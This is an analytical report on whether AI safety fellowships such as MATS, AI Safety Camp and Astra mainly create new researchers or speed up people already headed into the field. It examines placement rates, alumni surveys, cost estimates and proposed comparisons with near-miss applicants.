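# Do AI safety fellowships mainly produce researchers or research?

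## What do these fellowships do, and what does the claim say?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers study how to make these systems do what people intend, how to test them for dangerous abilities, and how governments and companies should handle them. The field is small. Ryan Kidd, who heads the training program MATS, estimates that it has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. A common way to enter it is through a fellowship, a program of weeks or months in which newcomers do safety research under a mentor or project lead. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) estimates that at least $70 million has gone into fellowships and similar programs, and cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. That is a lot for a field of this size, although the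 two headcounts aren't directly comparable because some people do several programs.

Fellows usually finish with a piece of research, often a paper. Organisers often say that the paper matters less than the person who wrote it, and that fellowships mainly produce researchers. What this claim could mean depends a good deal on how a program runs.

### From application to job

MATS began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and the letters now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Admission takes months. Applicants fill in a general form, sit a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. Those who pass take a second round that, for hands-on machine learning work, tests coding and research judgement. They then apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. Mentors interview and rank candidates, candidates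 submit their own rankings, and MATS matches the two to make offers. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers, to work with roughly 100 mentors, according to an analysis of MATS selection data.

The next MATS cohort runs for twelve weeks from January 19, 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month, cover housing, meals and travel, and provide up to $16,000 a month for computing if the work is technical. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also see a research manager, a staff member who keeps the project moving. In MATS's *Autumn 2026* program, fellows were to write a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end.

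Fellows can then stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months if their mentors endorse them and their plan and presentation do well in a blind review. About three quarters of fellows continue, and MATS calculates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time people spend in the program. It is therefore a bit misleading to call MATS a three-month fellowship, as people usually do, because for most fellows it lasts nine months or more, which is long enough to finish a serious paper.

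AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is much cheaper. Its 2026 edition ran online and part-time from January to April. People with some research experience proposed projects the previous autumn, the organisers helped improve the proposals, and the project leads then picked their own teams. Leads had to put in at least ten hours a week. When it invited proposals, AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends and hoped at best to pay participants in low-income countries. The edition had 27 public projects. For the next edition, the twelfth, AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 to cover basic costs, including organisers' salaries. That is about what MATS budgets for three fellows' stipends and computing in summer 2027, at $43,200 each, excluding housing.

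Astra, run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, is more like a job. Fellows work there full-time for five months on $8,400 a month, with up to $15,000 a month for computing in the empirical stream. Host organisations pitch projects to them, and each fellow settles on one with a mentor. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* says a "talent mobilization team" then helps people into permanent roles. The *Astra Fellowship* page tells applicants that many will probably join one of the participating organisations, so for those fellows Astra is partly a long work trial.

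### One hire, several explanations

If a physics graduate goes through one of these programs and works at a safety organisation two years later, she counts toward the program's placement rate, the share of alumni who work in AI safety at some later date. That rate doesn't measure what the program did for her.

Conversion means bringing someone into the field who would otherwise not have entered it, such as a fellow who might have gone into finance. If conversion is the main effect, then near-miss applicants, those rejected just below the cutoff, should mostly be working on something else years later. Programs should also gain the most by admitting people who were not already on their way into the field.

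Perhaps she would have entered the field anyway, a year or two later and after more fumbling, and the fellowship only accelerated this. In that case, applicants who narrowly missed a place should also enter the field, just more slowly. The gap between them and the fellows would be wide after one year and might almost vanish after five, so the result depends heavily on when someone counts.

She may have come to find out whether she liked research and was any good at it, which is called fit-testing. Her friend in the same cohort tried the work, disliked it and went back to software engineering. He got what he came for, but he lowers the program's placement rate. A program that is good at fit-testing should see some people leave early and the rest stick with it.

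Or she was good enough from the start and nobody who was hiring knew it. Screening shows employers and funders who is likely to be able, so they have less searching to do. If so, the admission letter and the mentor's reference would account for most of the fellowship's effect. Three months of research could teach her very little, and the fellowship would still be useful to her employer. Equally able applicants who narrowly missed admission would struggle to get noticed. The field might not gain a researcher at all if the employer would have found someone as good for the same post.

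Fellowships also have two effects that don't show up in a graduate's career. Mentors learn to supervise, which should show in the teams they later lead, and some fellows start organisations. If most of the value comes from those organisations, a few founders could matter more than everyone else in their cohort combined, and a funder would learn almost nothing from looking at the average alumnus.

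All of these can be true of one program. Thomas-Walters points out that claiming a program got someone into a role faster is different from claiming it reached someone who would never have found the field, and that the two claims need different evidence.

### Who holds which version

The clearest case for conversion comes from outside the programs, though not from far outside. AI Safety Camp commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Arb Research, two of whose directors are alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin, who published it in 2024, borrow a simple model from the economics of growth:

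Field productivity = (number of researchers) × (researcher effort) × (researcher productivity) × (researcher allocation)

Allocation measures how well the field matches people to projects, on a scale from 0 to 1. Screening would raise it by giving funders a better signal of skill. Holton and Yagudin argue that effort, productivity and allocation all have upper limits, while the number of researchers can keep growing. They also doubt that a short camp changes the other factors for long. So they treat new researchers as the camp's main contribution and set the rest aside as too hard to measure.

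The ceilings matter less than this suggests. When factors are multiplied, a 10% rise in any one of them raises the total by 10%. A ceiling on allocation only limits progress when the field gets near it, and a young field with an inefficient job market may be far from it. The model gives a reason to expect conversion to dominate over decades, but it doesn't show that conversion is what a given program does best next year.

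Kidd objected in a comment under the assessment. He wrote that a large part of MATS's impact comes from speeding up people who might enter AI safety anyway but would take much longer to become competent. Producing a researcher takes a long time, he argued, and many drop out on the way. It often requires an apprenticeship, because much of what mentors know is hard to write down. Mentors are scarce, and few people qualify to become one. A community and a curriculum also help. He therefore believed the field would benefit substantially less if MATS's budget went to grants for independent researchers instead. Without MATS, he wrote, junior researchers would find a grant and move to a research hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails".

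This is a good argument that training is in short supply, but a less direct one for acceleration. If mentors are that scarce and so many people drop out, then some MATS fellows would never have become safety researchers without the program, and those are conversions. The balance favors acceleration because the people MATS admits are already well on their way to becoming safety researchers. Kidd noted that the program strongly advises applicants to take an introductory safety course first, and that most applicants come through personal recommendations or from that course. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reported that by January 2026 applicants in practice needed some tangible research output to get in.

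Kidd put this more bluntly in 2026, when he replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS exists above all to speed talented people into safety careers. He wrote that the program does not aim to be entirely counterfactual, meaning it accepts that some hires would have happened without it. He also thinks that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, is probably only a few years away, which would make speed valuable. If only the next four years of safety research count, starting someone a year early is worth a quarter as much as recruiting an equally able person who would never have come, compared with a fortieth as much over a forty-year career. So part of the disagreement about acceleration is about how much time is left. MATS is not perfectly consistent here, though, because it has also described its main goal as growing the research field, which fits conversion at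 least as well.

Kidd also complained that the Arb assessment left out the training of research leads. He thinks the number of people who can scope and run a project is the main limit on how large the field can get, and says that several mentors, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, credit MATS with helping them become research leads. Linda Linsefors, then an organiser of AI Safety Camp, welcomed the point about research leads and accepted much of what Kidd said about MATS, but denied that it applied to the camp, which she called "very much not like MATS". MATS has a few well-known mentors and has to arrange everything around their schedules. The camp sets a lower bar for its leads, so it can have many more of them, and some learn the job as they go. Its participants also don't move in one direction along a pipeline, since a research lead one year may join someone else's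 team the next.

In its 2025 funding appeal, AI Safety Camp emphasized fit-testing, calling itself "primarily a learning-by-doing training program" in which people try out a role by working on a concrete project. It also described itself as part incubator and part talent funnel, and quoted an alumnus, Ariel Gil, who guesses that without the camp he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later. Gil is describing acceleration, whereas the camp's evaluators assumed that conversion was what mattered.

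Constellation mostly emphasises jobs. It says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and that it wants to place even more people in the highest-impact roles. The placement figure is compatible with every version of the claim, so citing it doesn't commit Constellation to any of them. Constellation also offers help to fellows who want to start something new. It reports that Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, and later co-founded the AI Futures Project. It is hard to say whether the program's product in that case was the people, the organisation or the report.

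### Where the papers come in

In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, listed six purposes the camp could serve: educating newcomers, offering something like university class projects, letting people test their fit, forming groups that outlast the camp, helping skilled people signal their ability to employers, and producing research of value in itself. He had guessed that the camp was 35% about signalling, 25% about research and 15% about learning. After interviewing a sample of participants and mentors, he changed his estimate to 35% testing fit, 30% signalling and 15% research. People liked their projects, but they knew the camp was short and mainly wanted to make something they could be proud of. They often valued what they had learned about themselves.

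These are one person's impressions, and Steiner admits that people who join the camp were already getting more involved in the field. The finding that participants got surprisingly little from their mentors, most of whom had little time to give, fits poorly with Kidd's argument. Apprenticeship can't be why the early camps worked, though it may be why MATS does.

The camp's program coordinator broadly agreed with Steiner's weights for past editions, but expected research and fit-testing to swap places in future in-person camps, with research at 35%. The coordinator also argued that even where the results had been modest, trying to do rigorous research together was how people got real traction on the field's problems. If that is right, a program that neglects the research can't expect to produce good researchers.

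All three programs publicize their papers. MATS's front page lists more than 215 publications, over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 (59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each) next to the share of its alumni who work in the field. The camp's summary of its tenth edition, *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, lists published papers alongside moves into full-time safety work.

Some programs put research output first. The Anthropic Fellows program, run by the company that makes the Claude models, pays $3,850 a week for four months of work on an empirical project, with the stated goal of a public output such as a paper submission. LASR Labs, in London, puts people in teams of three or four, gives each person £15,000 for thirteen weeks, and has every team write and submit a paper. It calls itself "built for research output" and contrasts this with programs that centre on individual mentorship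 or open-ended exploration. So the claim that fellowships mainly produce researchers does not fit every program. Yet LASR also tells applicants that the paper will give them a published result to show and evidence that they can do research when they apply for a full-time job. An employer who hires someone because of that paper is using the fellowship to screen candidates.

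## What do programs measure, and what have they found?

Most programs that publish results report a placement rate first, meaning the share of alumni who work in AI safety. To calculate it, a program lists its alumni and finds out what each of them does now. Some alumni are hard to find, and people can disagree about whether a PhD or a short grant to work alone counts.

### Placement rates

According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, the program's front page, 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and 75% of alumni now work in the field. In June 2026 MATS (2026) was still advertising 80%, but only for people who had graduated before 2025. The lower figure doesn't mean that MATS has got worse at placing people, because many recent fellows will still be in the extension or looking for a job. MATS counted 446 fellows when it invited applications for summer 2026,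 so nearly three in ten of the 631 are newer than that. MATS stated the cutoff date in one call for applicants, but in a later one it gave "approximately 80%" for alumni in general.

Astra's figure of over 80% is harder to interpret. Constellation doesn't say how many people were in the first cohort, or when and how it determined what jobs they had. It also doesn't define an AI safety role, and the employers it names include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where many jobs have little to do with safety. Some of the placements were with the fellows' own hosts. For example, Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates AI models, during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Host organisations evidently find people through Astra, though they may have been able to find some of them without it.

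For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA in Cambridge and the governance fellowship at GovAI. About 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted.

The bigger problem is that Clay could only include people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, by his estimate a third to a half of all alumni. Alumni who have left the field, for example to go back to banking, have less reason to mention it. If none of the missing alumni worked in the field, the true rate would be between 27% and 40%. That is surely too low, because some established researchers also drop an old fellowship from their profile, as a commenter pointed out. But an 80% rate among people who still list their fellowship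 does little to verify the programs' own figures.

Clay also found that 11.1% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, which he thought inefficient. The share was 20.2% for ERA and 6.9% for MATS. A reply compared this to students doing several internships, which seems fair, since one summer is not long to change careers. But repeat fellowships make placement figures hard to add up across programs, because someone who does ERA, then MATS, then gets a job counts as a success for both, even though the field has gained at most one researcher.

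### What alumni report

The most detailed published evidence on MATS alumni is a survey from early to mid 2024. MATS asked people from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, about their careers, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. That includes the 49% of respondents who had jobs or internships and the 29% who were working independently.

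If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 didn't answer. The share of all alumni in alignment work would be about 36% (0.78 × 0.46) if none of those 85 stayed in the field, and about 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. MATS acknowledged that its data was incomplete and said it was separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up. If the later 80% figure for people who graduated before 2025 came from that search, nonrespondents were probably about as likely to have stayed in the field as respondents.

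The 29% working independently are a mixed group. Some independent researchers do excellent work, and others live on short grants while they look for something better. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. If only jobs and internships count, the worst case falls to about 23%.

In the MATS survey, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The 78% can't be a share of all respondents, because only 68% had published. If it is a share of those who had published, it comes to about 53% of all respondents. MATS also combined the two answers, and "possibly" is weak evidence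 that a publication depended on the program.

Even a firm "probably" would be evidence about the paper, not its author. Without MATS, a physicist might have joined another safety group and written a different paper there. The survey contains less evidence of acceleration, which Kidd considers a large part of the program's effect. Only 10% said MATS sped up their publication by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. But Kidd was talking about careers, and MATS reported no similar figure for how much sooner people found work.

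The answers about hiring are more relevant to this report's question. About 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped with these applications, 49% credited better research or technical skills, 38% credited having something to show an employer, and only 8% said it hadn't contributed. Respondents also valued their peers slightly more than their mentors, with 82% calling peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. This is somewhat at odds with Kidd's emphasis on apprenticeship, although the mentors who helped least generally lacked time or experience.

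A few respondents thought MATS had done them some harm. One felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards and became less involved, but wondered whether this was "a realization for the better". That looks like successful fit-testing. Another respondent is a clear case of conversion: they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and were less than 70% sure the change was good.

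In 2026 Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. MATS's analysis of how it selects fellows includes some newer data from a survey of 123 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. MATS concludes that alumni name skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if one adds categories together. Better skills were the most common single answer, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The résumé and the reference are both screening signals, and together they have 51 mentions, so alumni seem to think screening was a good part of what they got from the program.

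The rest of that survey needs more caution. Its breakdown by cohort lists all 18 respondents from one group as working at a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced models) and 94% of them as working at AI safety organisations, which is probably a coding error. Responding was also voluntary, and successful people were more likely to respond, so MATS (2026) advises treating the survey results as an upper bound.

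All these questions ask people to imagine how their lives would otherwise have gone. In 2022, three summer fellowships tried a better method, asking fellows the same questions at the start and the end. The programs were SERI at Stanford (where MATS began), CERI in Cambridge and CHERI in Switzerland. They covered existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival, and fellows ranked AI first among them. At the start, fellows gave themselves, on average, about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in a job closely related to reducing such risks. The average had not measurably changed by the end, eight to ten weeks later.

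If people arrive that committed, a summer of research can't change many of their minds about the career, though it could still help them find work. CHERI's fellows started out less committed, and the organisers had deliberately admitted some people who knew less about the subject. Their answers changed more, in both directions. Four fellows became much less likely to pursue such a career, but CHERI also had the largest increase in any of the three programs. Programs that want to persuade more people to pursue these careers may have to accept more people who turn out not to be interested.

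The survey results were weaker for research skills. Fellows felt no more comfortable taking on a large research project at the end than at the start, though many had been confident already. They thought they had learned about as much as they would have in an academic internship of the same length. Networking was among the things they valued most, though remote fellows left with about four people they could ask for a career favour, compared with about ten for the others. Only 50 of the 78 fellows filled in the last survey, and only 25 of those could be matched to their answers in the first. Nobody asked the mentors whether the fellows had improved.

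ERA later published a list of what former CERI and ERA fellows were doing, and rightly told readers not to take it as proof of impact.

### Papers and citations

Outsiders can check a count of papers, which is an advantage over a survey. In June 2026, MATS counted more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations. It now counts more than 220 papers and over 19,000 citations, so papers grew by about a tenth while citations grew by more than half. Newly published papers can hardly explain that difference. Either the older papers kept collecting citations or MATS changed how it counts them, and in both cases readers can learn very little about the latest fellows from the total. Cumulative totals also almost never fall, so a program could get much worse and still report a record total every year.

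Some output counts measure attendance rather than research. Under the heading of impact, Apart Research's *About* page lists 8,700 participants in its "sprints", which are weekend research events open to anyone, alongside more than 60 publications and 100 fellows.

Publication rates by cohort are more useful because they account for the number of fellows. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* groups fellows by the last phase they completed, separating those who stopped after the main program from those who stayed for the extension.

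| MATS program | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | not listed |

The ninth program's publication record looks very poor, but its fellows had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the sixth. In every program with figures for both groups, fellows who stayed longer published more than those who didn't. The extra months may have given them time to finish their work. The difference could also be a selection effect, because MATS gives extensions to fellows whose mentors and reviewers rate them well, and those fellows might have published more even without the extra time. The table doesn't contain enough information to separate these explanations.

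Selection at admission also matters. MATS tried to predict from application data alone which fellows would publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its model ranked the one who published higher about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. The samples were small and MATS tested the model on the same people it had used to build it, so the real accuracy is probably lower. In the two latest programs, the most useful single predictor was a score for the applicant's earlier publications, which suggests that the fellows who publish after MATS are to some extent those who were already publishing.

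Publication counts can also include more than papers. After the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 75% of scholars had published results in some form, including forum posts and code. A good forum post can be worth more to the field than a weak conference paper, but both count equally.

### Organisations founded

According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. In a later call for applicants, MATS referred to more than 30 initiatives, including research teams as well as organisations. A count like this gives a large organisation and a three-person team the same weight. Unlike a placement rate, though, it gives some indication that alumni may be creating jobs for other people.

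The best-known case is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says on MATS's front page that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. His testimony is unusually good because he explains how MATS helped: founders need to know and trust each other, and the program let them watch each other work before committing. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, says something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about without MATS, but more than a year later.

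AI Safety Camp also counts Apollo. Its organisers' list of alumni careers, which Holton and Yagudin quote, includes two Apollo founders and four Apollo employees. Both programs could be right, since Apollo may have needed both the camp and MATS to exist, but a funder who adds up the two claims will then count it twice. In a comment under the assessment, Kidd brought up the Shapley value, a method from game theory that splits credit by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. If both programs were necessary, each would get half the credit for Apollo. Kidd noted that such shares are often hard to work out in practice.

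### The cost of a new researcher

The distinction between conversion and placement matters most for cost figures, and AI Safety Camp is the program with a published estimate of the cost per conversion. Holton and Yagudin counted people and didn't assess the quality of the research, partly because of their growth model. Quality is also hard to judge, because the alignment problem may have no solution and it is often unclear whether a piece of work makes AI safer or just more capable.

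Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of these, 21 (20.8%) had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. This is an optimistic estimate of conversion, because some of the 21 were already researchers in AI or a related field. Removing them left 8 people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course. Holton and Yagudin considered Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, representative of this group.

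Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 responses. Four people (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin estimated the rate at 5–10% and gave that range a 70% chance of being right for a camp run the same way.

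Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants, so a 5% rate gives five new researchers and a 10% rate gives ten. The cost per new researcher is the organisers' proposed budget, $60,000 to $300,000 a year, divided by that number.

| Yearly budget | 10 new researchers | 5 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

Most of this tenfold range comes from the budget, which the organisers could control. The conversion rate may be much less certain than the table implies. At a rate of 1.6%, the same budgets give about $37,000 to $187,000 per researcher, and at 20.8%, about $3,000 to $14,000. None of these figures includes the value of the participants' own time, which is large and mostly unpaid.

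For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many independent safety researchers, spent about $53,000 per person-year on grants for learning new skills. They argued that the camp would compare well even if every such grant produced a researcher who would otherwise not have worked in the field. That holds at their middle estimates of $12,000 to $30,000, but not at $60,000. They had no comparable figure for MATS, and cost per conversion would be a strange way to judge a program that mainly aims to speed people up.

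A discussion under the assessment shows how much the results also depend on how a researcher's work is valued. One author assumed that each new researcher would cost $30,000 and do ten years of work, which gives 333 researcher-years per $1 million. A commenter objected that the model he was comparing this with discounts future work by 20% a year and counts a research engineer as a tenth of a research scientist. The discount reduces ten years to about four and a half. If half the recruits also become engineers and their work counts for nothing, the total falls to about 75 researcher-years. A three-year delay before newcomers become productive would roughly halve that.

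The camp paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, and the organisers could comment on it before publication, as could the two Arb directors who are alumni of the camp. One of those directors, Gavin Leech, also appears in it as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. Holton investigated independently and had expected to find that nearly everyone was heading into AI safety anyway. He arrived at a modest rate and published a worst case of 1.6% next to it, which suggests that the payment didn't bias the result in the camp's favour. The judgement that those 8 people changed course because of the camp is less well supported. Holton and Yagudin based it on career histories, without comparing participants to rejected applicants. None of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited in 2026 had published such a comparison either.

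## Would these people have become researchers anyway?

Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional program evaluator who was new to AI safety, compared the public claims of 17 programs, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, Astra and LASR Labs. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one on the live page. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* reports that none of the 17 published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Programs that discussed the counterfactual (what would have happened without them) relied on asking participants.

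Some of the most favourable figures came with the least supporting detail. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory AI safety courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR's claim that 90% of its alumni work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. Thomas-Walters concluded that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. Kidd replied that MATS has the most money of these programs and shares a lot of data. That is a fair objection, and Thomas-Walters does call MATS one of the most transparent programs.

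### Would they have come anyway?

Thomas-Walters's main worry is a selection effect, where a program admits people who would have succeeded anyway and then takes credit for their success. In the alumni survey that MATS (2024) published, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks this may be the report's most significant finding, because people that keen are also the most likely to have gone into alignment research without MATS.

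She is probably right that many would have become researchers anyway, but the 30% is weak evidence for it. Someone keen enough to work for free may still have had no other offer, in which case they would not have become a researcher without the program. Being able to work unpaid also depends on savings, which have little to do with research ability.

Kidd argues from the fellows' choices instead. MATS pays modestly and carries less prestige than a job at a good safety organisation, so the best applicants would presumably take such a job if they could get one. This suggests that MATS was their best option at the time, though they might still have found a job six months later. In his earlier comment on the AI Safety Camp assessment, Kidd also wrote that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. If so, applicants who narrowly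 missed a place should still be struggling a year or two later, which MATS could check by looking them up.

### Comparing fellows with near-misses

Thomas-Walters proposes doing this with a regression discontinuity, a study design that estimates a program's effect by comparing people just above and just below an admission cutoff. Comparing fellows with everyone a program rejected would flatter the program, since many of the rejected were weaker candidates. But two applicants one point apart are about equally able, and another reviewer might have ranked them the other way round. The study would go like this:

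1. The evaluator chooses the outcome before seeing any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. The evaluator takes the scores from a past admission round and marks the cutoff.
3. Someone who doesn't know who got in looks up what the applicants on both sides are doing now, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings.
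4. The evaluator fits one line to the outcomes of rejected applicants and another to those of admitted applicants, to show how success rises with the score on each side.
5. The evaluator extends both lines to the cutoff. If the program has no effect, they should meet. A jump is the estimated effect on borderline applicants.

The program already has everyone's name, so the study avoids the main weakness of Clay's LinkedIn data, which missed alumni who don't mention their fellowship. But it raises a privacy problem, because applicants supplied their information for an admission decision. Thomas-Walters says a program would therefore need either new consent or a documented legal justification to use it in the study.

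Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of borderline fellows and 65% of near-misses work in AI safety after 18 months. About 65 of every 100 borderline fellows would have been working in the field anyway, so the program accounts for about 15 of the 80 who are. If those 15 would otherwise have entered two years later on average, the program adds 30 years of work. If they would never have entered, and each stays for ten years, it adds 150. The evaluator should therefore check again after several years to see whether the near-misses have caught up.

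### Would someone else have got the job?

Thomas-Walters also asks whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If employers could have filled 10 of those 15 jobs with equally able people from outside the field, the field gains only five researchers.

A near-miss study can't answer this question, and competition for jobs can distort its result. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for 145 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get about half, or 72 to 73. With it, employers use the fellowship as a signal, so fellows get 80 jobs and near-misses get 65. The study finds a 15-point gap, but the field has as many researchers as it would have had anyway. Employers may have saved some time, which has some value, but some of the fellows' jobs would otherwise have gone to near-misses.

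Only employers know what they would have done without a particular candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests a very short survey of hiring managers when they make an offer, asking who else was in the final group and whom they would have hired if this candidate had not applied. The only organisation she found doing something similar was the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 placements where an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

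### How hard would the study be?

The study needs a lot of people. A simple comparison needs about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 80% and 65% at the usual 5% significance level. A full regression discontinuity needs several times more, because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score that decided admission. If the true gap were only five points, 80% against 75%, even the simple comparison would need about 1,100 people per group, which is more than have ever gone through MATS. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, many of them to people far from the cutoff, and LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time.

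Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to pool their data, although the pooled results would reveal little about any one program. A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism feared that a small study that found no effect could do harm if funders read it as proof of failure. Another commenter pointed out that showing an effect is negligible requires a different test, called an equivalence test.

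The proposal doesn't address a further difficulty with MATS. In the summer 2026 round, language models helped score the applications, and roughly the top 600 reached a final stage where each stream ranked its own applicants. According to the MATS selection analysis, streams almost never ranked the lowest scorers in that stage. Applicants just above the score cutoff therefore had hardly any more chance of a place than those just below it, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show the program's effect.

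Comparing the last people each stream accepted with the first it put on its waitlist would be better. About 63 applicants were on waitlists that summer, so three rounds of that size would provide enough waitlisted applicants for the simple comparison.

Some near-misses will also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and that streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Other near-misses will have gone to Astra or LASR instead. An evaluator should keep all these people in the near-miss group, because removing them would exclude some of the most determined applicants. The evaluation then measures what someone gains by getting into MATS now instead of trying again or going elsewhere. This is what a funder wants to know when deciding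 whether to expand MATS, but it is much less useful for predicting what would happen if every fellowship closed.

### Objections from the programs

Kidd commented under the audit that MATS aims for speed. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes a study easier, because an evaluator can observe when people get their first safety job and compare the dates for fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection. Her answer seems right, although a first job is only a rough sign of competence. Someone could be hired quickly because of a famous mentor and still take years to become a good researcher.

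A commenter with a background in global health had suggested a randomised trial, and most of Kidd's other objections were to that idea. In the trial, MATS would draw lots among its best applicants and follow those who won and those who lost, perhaps for three to five years. Kidd said that mentors are volunteers who choose the fellows, and that the top mentors only want to work with the best people. He thought a slightly weaker cohort could do real damage by wasting those mentors' time when there may be only a few years left before artificial general intelligence. He added that MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

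These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants went on to do. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a retrospective study would not make any cohort worse or require mentors to take fellows they had not chosen. The wait isn't a problem either, because enough time has passed since the older cohorts. MATS has already analysed application data from five cohorts and linked it to what fellows later published. For this study, it would have to do the same for the people it turned down.

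A lottery could, however, help separate the effect of the fellowship itself from the signal of admission, which a retrospective study can't do. One commenter suggested giving the losers a certificate saying they had been selected but lost the draw. If employers trusted the certificate, losers would have much of the signal of admission without the mentoring, and any remaining gap between them and the winners would come mostly from the fellowship. MATS could limit the lottery to a few borderline places, but it would then take many cohorts to collect enough people.

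Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never shared the results. He suspected that its staff were better at this than most outside evaluators. A commenter replied that looking for the best available grants, as a grantmaker does, is a different task from measuring one program's effect. Kidd later agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better, but thought that such a team would need AI safety expertise that is hard to hire. That expertise matters much less for finding out whether a rejected applicant now works at a safety organisation than for judging whether research makes AI safer. Coefficient Giving's investigations may be excellent, but outsiders can't assess them and other programs can't learn from them.

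A harder objection is that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the value. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said it runs a cohort of 15 mostly for the best three, who often seem to achieve more than the other 12 together. A study of borderline applicants would never include those three. The commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism raised a similar worry. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to have entered the field without help, so a program may make more difference to borderline applicants.

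None of them has data on this. Her reply is plausible for getting a job, but less so for starting an organisation. Marius Hobbhahn would surely have found safety work without MATS, but he says Apollo would almost certainly not exist without it. A program could greatly change what its best fellows do in the field even if they would have entered it anyway.

The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only for a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond and a full cost per outcome, and that it chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group yet but aims to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort. MATS is a larger program than this bootcamp, so it should be able to do the same.

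### Untested or untestable?

The claim that fellowships mainly produce researchers is falsifiable, because each version of it implies predictions that could turn out wrong. It can look unfalsifiable because there are several versions.

| Version | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Conversion | Five years later, near-misses work in AI safety as often as fellows |
| Acceleration | Near-misses find their first safety job as soon as fellows |
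| Fit-testing | Few fellows change their plans, and those who stay quit later jobs as often as people who never did a fellowship |
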